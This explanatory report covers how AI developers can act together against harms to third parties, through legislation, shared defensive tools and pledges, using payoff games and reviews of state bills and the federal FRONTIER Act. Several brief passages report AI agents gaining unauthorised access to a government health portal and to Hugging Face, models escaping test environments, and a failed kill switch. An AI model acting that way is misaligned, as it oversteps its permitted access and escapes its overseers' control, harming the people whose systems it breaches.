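# How AI developers can act together on legislation and defensive tools against harms to third parties

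## Harms that one developer cannot prevent alone

AI developers are the companies that train the artificial intelligence models behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. Most of a developer's safety work is on its own models, which it tests, trains to refuse dangerous requests and monitors for abuse. People can still be harmed by another company's model, or by what a criminal or a government does with a model. Developers can reduce that harm together by supporting laws that apply to the whole industry, warning one another of attacks, and building tools that hospitals, software maintainers and others can use to protect themselves.

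Third-party harm is harm from an AI system to people who neither made it nor chose to use it, such as a patient harmed when an attacker uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers. The term excludes harm to a customer who takes bad advice from a chatbot he signed up for.

Some harms that a developer cannot prevent alone come from a rival firm's model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The country's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). No safeguard on Anthropic's or Google's own models could have kept that agent out of the portal.

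These harms can come from criminals. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that malicious actors already use AI to scale up their attacks and to attempt things that once took more skill. If a gang uses a model to find a way into a water utility's systems, households that have never used an AI product could lose their water supply.

The threat can also come from a government. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to read once they have the means, as La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported. The agency did not name the adversaries, but a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate. AI developers had told the agency about recent discoveries that affect some encryption systems in current use. US agencies did not see an immediate and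 widespread threat in these discoveries. If that changes, people whose messages have already been collected could have them read, without having had any say in the matter.

### Why a developer's own safeguards leave these harms in place

A developer's safeguards work only on its own model. Someone refused by one company can try another, or download a model and run it themselves. VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense*, a trade site's summary of OpenAI's plan, likewise says that attackers will get useful AI through public systems, open-source alternatives or other services.

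If a developer's model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can turn to the next best model within reach, so the refusal prevents only the additional harm that the first model would have made possible. Suppose an attacker targets 120 hospitals. He would break into one in ten (12) with the best model and one in twelve (10) with the best alternative, so the refusal saves two hospitals. With no useful alternative, it might have saved nearly all 12. Refusals therefore matter most while one developer is well ahead, and less as the others catch up. They still help, since a worse tool slows the attacker and leads to more mistakes, but the developer that refuses cannot control how much worse the alternative is.

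Openly released models make the gap permanent. A company that keeps a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own servers can correct the model, close an abuser's account or shut the model down. Once the company publishes the weights, other people have copies on their own machines, and some will remove the safeguards, for example by abliteration, an edit to the weights that stops a model from refusing requests. Even a legally required recall would not help much, because recalls depend on owners wanting the defect fixed, and people who remove a model's safeguards do so on purpose.

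Governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026. The developers among them acknowledged both the risk from removed safeguards and the value of open models for research. They also promised mechanisms to shut models down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

Other firms' safeguards also fail, so however careful one company is, the public remains exposed to its least careful competitors. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their closed test environments. In one incident that month, an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

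### Rules, tools and promises

Developers can jointly address harm that arises outside their own products, either by supporting rules that apply to everyone or by supplying tools to protect people from it.

A law can bind every firm in a market, including those that would prefer not to have it. On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's briefing *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to maintain security controls, let independent evaluators examine their models and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that did not. The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date, or defined which companies the scheme covers. A law of this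 kind narrows the gap between careful and careless suppliers, so a user whom one firm refuses has fewer others to turn to. However, one country's law does little about a model that somebody trains elsewhere or has already downloaded.

A defensive tool is software, data or model access that helps others prevent, detect or repair harm. It works on the target of an attack. When a hospital repairs a flaw in its network, no attacker can get in through that flaw, regardless of which model they use or what its developer thinks about safety. This doesn't require the consent of a rival developer or a foreign government, but the hospital has to receive the repair and install it.

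This was the reasoning behind an open letter of August 2026, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months, and argued that sharing tools and verified fixes "lets one organization's work help protect many others". They asked frontier developers to provide model access, funding, training and hands-on help, especially to hospitals and utilities that cannot pay for these themselves.

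A unilateral promise is one firm's statement about its own conduct, which the firm can usually withdraw. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. That kept one risky product off the market but did not change other firms' products. Even if several firms make the same promise on the same day, their promises are still unilateral unless someone can hold them to it.

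Public goods and free riding help explain why rules and tools are harder to get than promises. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published repair to widely used software is a good example, since any number of companies can install it. Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it, as a developer does when it lets its competitors pay for repairs that its own customers also depend on. A good law can be a public good too, and firms can free ride on the lobbying that produces it.

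The third term, dual use, describes anything that serves both defence and attack. A model that finds software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, which limits how freely developers can share such tools. If developers restrict a powerful model to defenders they trust, the model is no longer fully a public good, although the repairs it leads to still can be. Even a repair carries some risk until users install it, because an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was.

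### Who takes part

The same few groups appear throughout the subject, and some companies belong to more than one of them.

- Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models and know first what those models can do.
- Makers of open models, among them the French company Mistral AI, publish weights that anyone can download, run and alter.
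- Firms that deploy AI build other companies' models into their own products and services; the industry-backed principles that King Charles III presented in London on 4 December 2026 would have them share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" with developers, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported.
- Security defenders are the people who find and repair weaknesses, whether they work for a security company, run the network of a hospital or maintain open-source software without pay.
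- Legislatures, from the US Congress to the parliaments of single states, write the rules that bind everyone.
- Competition authorities police agreements between rivals, and they can be hard to persuade: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, called himself "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while they lobby for new regulation.
- Civil-society groups press for stronger rules and check what companies do with their promises; the French group CeSIA, for example, complained that the Paris declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported.

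### The 2023 commitments and what followed

The first large attempt at joint action was a set of promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies followed in September and Apple in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers the following:

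- red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, with outside experts among the testers
- information sharing with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards
- protection of unreleased model weights against theft
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws
- watermarks or provenance data (information that records where a file came from) for AI-generated sound and images
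- public reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- work on problems such as disease and climate change.

Several of these commitments affect people other than the signatory's own customers, most obviously the second. In the July version, however, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. This excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and would have excluded a new model slightly less powerful than the leading one. The September version instead made the comparison with each company's own most advanced model. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

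In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the protection of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without saying how, and companies had not promised to publish anything about most of the commitments, so the scores probably understate what they did. The scores also show how little an outsider could verify. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the design of the commitments, which had no penalties and no system for monitoring them.

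The results on information sharing are the most relevant to joint action. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only seven earned the point for a forum that shares information on risks. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The Forum itself may not explain the gap, because its members at the time were among the largest AI companies, with the most staff to write and publish safety documents.

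Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announced the commitments, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted. In their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised common safety tests and a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the members later signed an agreement to share information about threats. Coordination sped up in 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and coordinate on safety standards, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according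 to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were also planning their own standards body. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver from competition law for such coordination, but Lehane thought it was unnecessary.

The pledges of late 2026 fix some of the faults of the 2023 pledges. Companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An outsider can check a deadline more easily than a general intention to advance safety research. Nine governments and nine companies back the Paris declaration, but BetaKit's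 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that how anyone would enforce it was not yet clear.

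## Why each developer does less than all would want

Companies that sincerely want a safer industry can still break the promises they make one another, because a promise does not lower the cost of safety. Economists call this a collective-action problem. All members of a group would gain from a joint effort, but each gains more by leaving the effort to the others. Two small games show how this problem arises among AI developers. Their numbers can be read as millions of dollars but are only illustrative.

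### A precaution that costs sales

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each can take a precaution, such as an extra month of testing before a release. The precaution costs a developer 3. A developer that takes it alone also loses 5 in sales to its faster rival. If both take it, neither loses sales to the other, and each saves 4 because fewer accidents scare customers away. If only one takes it, neither saves the 4, because one careless developer is enough to cause the accidents.

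The table gives one firm's payoff.

| | The rival takes the precaution | The rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes the precaution | +1 | −8 |
| This firm skips it | +5 | 0 |

If both firms act, each saves 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one acts, it pays 3 and loses 5 in sales to the other. Each firm therefore does better by not acting, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 1 if the rival acts, and 0 instead of −8 if the rival does not. So neither firm acts and both earn nothing, although each could have earned 1 if both had acted.

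If the two firms promise each other to test, none of the four numbers changes. A firm can still earn 5 by cheating if it trusts its rival, and it still expects to lose 8 by keeping its word if it doesn't.

A binding rule helps by changing the payoffs. If the expected fine is above 4, a firm does better to comply as long as its rival complies too. If it is above 8, the firm does better to comply even if the rival cheats. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the actual fines have to be twice as large. A law that reliably binds both firms gives each of them +1, compared with 0 without it, so both have a reason to want the law. A company can therefore sensibly lobby for a rule that it would not follow on its own.

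Not every company will support the rule. Suppose one of the two is a smaller developer with few safety staff, for which the same testing costs 6. Under the rule it ends up with 4 − 6 = −2, compared with 0 if nobody tests, so it opposes the rule. It would do best under a rule that binds only its rival, which would earn it 5. But if the testing also spares people outside the industry 20 in harm, the original rule still benefits society by 19 after counting both firms.

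Firms are more likely to keep a promise to take a precaution when they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each of two firms takes the precaution until the other skips it, and then never takes it again. A firm that skips it first earns 5 in that round and nothing afterwards, while each firm earns 1 per round if both keep taking it. Keeping the promise therefore earns more if the firms expect more than five rounds. This works only if each firm can see what the other did and neither believes the race is nearly over.

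### A tool that mostly protects outsiders

The other game is about a defensive tool, such as a program that finds flaws in widely used software. Five developers would each gain 4 from it. Everyone else, including hospitals and utilities, would gain a combined 60, so the tool is worth 80 to society.

Suppose a defensive tool costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. No developer builds it alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 4. Two would gain only 8 between them. Three would gain 12, so they can split the cost, pay 3.33 each and end up 0.67 better off. All three are needed, because if one drops out, the other two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4 to them, and the tool doesn't get built. The remaining two developers get the tool for nothing. Every developer would rather be one of those two, so the argument about who pays could go on for a long time. Splitting the cost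 five ways, at 2 each, looks fairer but is less stable, because any one developer can leave knowing that the others would still go ahead.

If the tool costs 25, even a perfect agreement among the five firms would not get it built, because each would pay 5 to gain 4. The tool is still worth 80 in total, but 60 of that goes to people outside the agreement. Cooperation can therefore stop the firms from free riding on one another without making them take account of the benefits to outsiders.

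A government could close the gap with a grant of 6. The firms would then pay the remaining 19, or 3.80 each, and the public would get protection worth 60 for the 6 it spent. All five firms would have to take part, since four of them would gain only 16, less than the 19 needed. Legal liability for harm to outsiders could also work, by giving the firms a financial stake in some of the 60.

### Group size, and who lobbies

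The economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that one member of a group will pay for a public good without help if its own gain exceeds the full cost. In the tool game, the five developers share a gain of 20 equally, so each gains 4 from a tool that costs 10, and none will build it alone. If one developer stood to gain 12 of the 20, it would build the tool alone and the other four would pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An industry with one dominant firm may therefore supply more shared tools than an industry of equals, although the dominant firm will stop at the amount that suits itself.

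Each firm has less reason to contribute as the group grows. In Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), each of two identical firms gets half the benefit of anything it does for the industry, each of ten gets a tenth, and each of a million gets a millionth. Firms in a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, so they can bargain. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done its part. Professional associations, for example, offer members insurance and access to publications. A group of AI developers could similarly send its threat warnings only to companies that supply their own.

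Lobbying for a law has the same problem, because the law is a public good for the industry. Olson's example was a tariff, which raises the price every producer receives, including those that did not campaign for it.

Frontier developers are few enough to overcome this problem, but the people AI might harm are too numerous. Olson observed that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and includes most of them. Developers' lobbying shouldn't replace the public's, because companies have the most reason to pay for campaigns that benefit them, and a law that mainly protects outsiders resembles the tool that costs 25.

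### Whose effort counts

Free riding is worse for some kinds of protection than for others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. It compares systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the weakest effort or on the best one.

When developers search open-source software for flaws, their efforts roughly add up. In Varian's basic model of this situation, the developer with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. If the developers are all alike, adding more of them does not increase the total effort, even though the best amount rises with the number who benefit.

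Protection against misuse often depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards, at least among models that are about equally capable, because a criminal can switch to that developer's model. The developer with the least to gain from safety, relative to its costs, therefore sets the level of protection for everyone. Where costs differ, having more developers weakens protection, because it is more likely that one of them finds safety very expensive.

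A promise can help here. If the precaution game had no lost sales, a firm that acted alone would lose only 3, and a firm that skipped the precaution would always earn 0. Each firm would then take the precaution if it were more than 75% sure that the other would, and a credible promise can provide that confidence. Promises are useless in the original game because the firms compete for sales. Varian also found that making firms pay for any failure, however careful they were, does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A legal standard of care can, because a firm that falls short pays for the harm and all firms have the same level to aim for.

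When anyone can copy a tool, everyone's protection depends on the best version that any one company builds. If one company builds an excellent detector for AI-generated fakes and gives it away, nobody needs the second-best detector. Ideally, the company that can build the tool at the lowest cost would do so. In Varian's model, the company with the highest benefit relative to its cost builds it, and that may be a different company. A company that can commit early to doing nothing may even shift the job to a rival that values the tool less, and everyone may end up with a worse tool.

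Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their experiments supported the prediction that free riding is lowest when a group's result depends on its weakest effort and highest when it depends on its best effort. If that carries over to AI companies, each is most likely to wait for the others when the group needs a shared tool.

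### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers while all three worked at OpenAI. They identified five factors that make a company more willing to develop its systems responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

- High trust: the company thinks it likely that the others will cooperate.
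- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone does.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- Low advantage: it gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: it loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last four are the four cells of the payoff table. Trust is a probability, p, and a company cooperates if its expected payoff from doing so is higher:

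p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (it cooperates alone) > p × (it cheats alone) + (1 − p) × (both cheat)

With the numbers of the precaution game, this becomes 9p − 8 > 5p, so p would have to exceed 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even complete trust would not be enough. An expected fine of 6 for skipping the precaution lowers the right-hand side to 5p − 6, and a firm then cooperates if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Building trust is therefore worth more once a penalty is in place.

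Askell and colleagues suggested ways to change several factors at once. Outside scrutiny of a developer's work makes cheating easier to detect, which raises trust, reduces what honest firms stand to lose if others cheat, and makes cheating less tempting. Joint safety research lets firms share solutions that each would otherwise have to find alone. Companies that meet high standards could get early access to new computing hardware. All of this is harder when two developers are nearly tied, because a small delay can put either one behind.

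Economists returned to the subject in 2026 with models of races in which a catastrophe would ruin every competitor. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety and research towards stronger models. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting research speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

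In Gan's model, developers delay less than all of them would want mainly because each could win a prize by arriving early. At racing speed, another month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard (the running total of monthly risk) by 0.083. Without the prize, labs would accept a month's delay for a cut of just 0.0075. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Gan also applied the model to the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He concluded that the accord's audits would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up.

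These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model put half their computing power into research. Gan therefore assumes that labs race this hard, and the model shows only what a common rule would change if they did. If the dangerous stretch lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that share.

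*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which firms can show restraint without any rule. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern that no firm gains by leaving on its own), and a leader will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, much as either pattern can in the precaution game with a fine between 4 and 8. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

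The result depends on the disaster hurting the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms also weighed losses to society. Gan's common limit likewise serves the labs' joint interest and leaves out losses to anyone else. An attack that shuts a hospital but leaves the developer's profits intact would give the firms in these models no reason to slow down.

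### The employee letter and Anthropic's pledge

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and there were more than 1,200 by the next. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

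As the precaution game would predict, people at firms that will not slow down by themselves are asking for something that binds everyone. The letter may also have helped a little with trust, because each company now knows that senior people at its rivals share the worry. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter is still weak evidence, because signing required very little sacrifice, and a company that simply preferred to keep going would also find it convenient to say that it could not stop alone.

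Anthropic had already changed a policy on these grounds. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic described this change as "driven by a collective action problem", and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that problem was the company's main justification.

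The models fit the history only in part. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) said that it had on its own, and at reasonable cost, introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy. The loss from taking that precaution alone was evidently much smaller than 8, and one company's example may have encouraged others. Anthropic expected more difficulty at higher levels of safeguards, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company cannot buy that protection even if every competitor agrees to buy it too, so free riding is not the only obstacle.

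Anthropic also attributed the change to slow government action and to tests that often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz saw the change as abandoning earlier commitments and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. We can't tell from this episode whether competition made the pledge untenable or made it easier to drop a pledge that had become inconvenient.

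### When safety pays for itself

Many companies take precautions voluntarily. In the precaution game, a firm that acts alone loses 5 in sales, but customers might prefer the safer product. If the careful firm won more than 3 in extra sales, the precaution would pay for itself and the firms would need neither a promise nor a rule. Askell and colleagues accept that markets normally encourage such precautions, because buyers avoid products they know are dangerous, accidents damage reputations, and courts award compensation. They also point out that speed may be worth less than developers suppose, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

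Competition can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which build products on it. In the model, the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive all the value its safety work adds further down the supply chain. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position.

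These incentives seem to explain some recent restraint. After break-ins by its own agents, OpenAI cancelled its September 2026 release, even though no rule bound its rivals. People could connect the break-ins to OpenAI, so it had a reputation to protect. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a similar incentive. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but each unsafe choice adds to a risk that the company itself bears.

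The people who choose an AI system often don't bear the harm it does to third parties. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the person who chose the car. Buyers also struggle to judge how safe AI systems are, and the developers may not know either. Drug companies have strong reasons to hurry but still test their products, which Askell and colleagues attribute to regulation and liability as well as market pressure.

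Liability is also capped, since a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth 50 runs a 1% risk of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the developer can lose at most 50, so its own expected loss is only 0.5. It would refuse to spend 3 to remove the risk, even though doing so would spare society an expected harm of 10. A court can also make a developer pay only if someone can show that its model was involved. If an attack disables a hospital's computers, a patient harmed as a result may never find out which model the attacker used.

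## How developers support, draft and oppose AI laws

A developer that wants a rule to bind its rivals as well as itself has to get a legislature to pass it. Companies try to influence bills in five main ways: they endorse them in public, negotiate the wording in private, write bills of their own, work through trade associations, or fund election campaigns. Only the finished law can oblige a company to do anything, but some of these methods require more of a company than others, and so reveal more about what it wants.

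Endorsing a bill is the easiest way for a developer to support it, and the endorsement can be partial. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that endorses part of a bill can still lobby against the rest or withdraw its support later, at the risk of some embarrassment.

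Negotiating a bill's wording in private often matters more than supporting or opposing it in public. A company's lobbyists send the bill's sponsor new wording, explain what the company would accept, and bargain. The public usually sees the final text without learning who asked for which changes. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI legislation in New York and Illinois before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She therefore expected a federal bill modelled on those laws to meet less resistance from the industry.

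A company can also write a whole bill and look for a legislator to introduce it, as Anthropic did in October 2026. A draft bill reveals more about the company's position than an endorsement does, because the company has to specify numbers and definitions. But the company doesn't have to follow its draft before it becomes law, or support the bill after Congress changes it.

Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, so a member can benefit from opposition to a bill without publicly opposing it itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

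Campaign money is the hardest of the five to take back. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A donation to a super PAC is better evidence of what the donor wants than a statement, although the donor may want things besides AI policy.

### State bills: from liability to disclosure

California's SB 1047 was the first major attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models, and developers disagreed about it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed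 an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation led to harm, the state's attorney general could have sued.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes caused by their carelessness, rather than enforce detailed rules before anything had gone wrong. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of the changes, and in August Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules of this kind belonged in federal law. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost,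 regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky.

In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which dropped the liability and the shutdown requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The final version dropped the outside audits included in an earlier one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August it had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the US government.

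New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, lowered the fines and brought the text close to California's. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to disclose safety practices and report incidents, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it.

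Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, making it the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether a frontier developer complies with its own safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations. In July, Lehane described OpenAI's approach as "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. A developer that has already agreed to much the same terms in three large states has little to lose if the rest of the country adopts them.

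California had also been considering who should check AI developers. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to certify them. In its original form, the bill offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification, supported it. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their conduct. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor, which is why Illinois was first to require this.

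A later proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. That is three evaluations a year, compared with one in Illinois, and they would cover the danger of the models as well as the company's compliance with its own plan. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic was presumably in favour, since its own draft bill also calls for regular outside evaluation. The proposal had apparently not become law by late November 2026, since a survey of frontier laws by the lawyer Jonathan Tam at that time covered California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut but not Massachusetts.

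### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed any comparable law by December 2026. The proposal that got the most attention began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the rules for the most powerful models into the separate FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

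The bill sorts developers into three tiers by what they train and what they spend. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out what each would owe:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks when it deploys the model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control or a theft of model weights.
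- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess a developer's safety practices.

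The annual audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do. The verification organization would judge whether the company's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and it could demand unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would last 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding, last 90 days, and lapse unless the secretary made a fresh one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million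 per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules.

When Trahan's office collected praise for the bill in late July, it quoted think tanks and advocacy groups but no AI developers. In the office's press release, *What They’re Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he thought it would be hard to pass. OpenAI's endorsement in September was therefore a real change. The company had supported state bills before, but CBS News described this as the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, so its endorsement doesn't show that it accepts the secretary's power to stop a model.

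### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that the draft put into legal form a framework it had published in June (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covered developers of very large models only if they had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents, test their models, and let registered outside evaluators examine them. Developers could pay the evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result.

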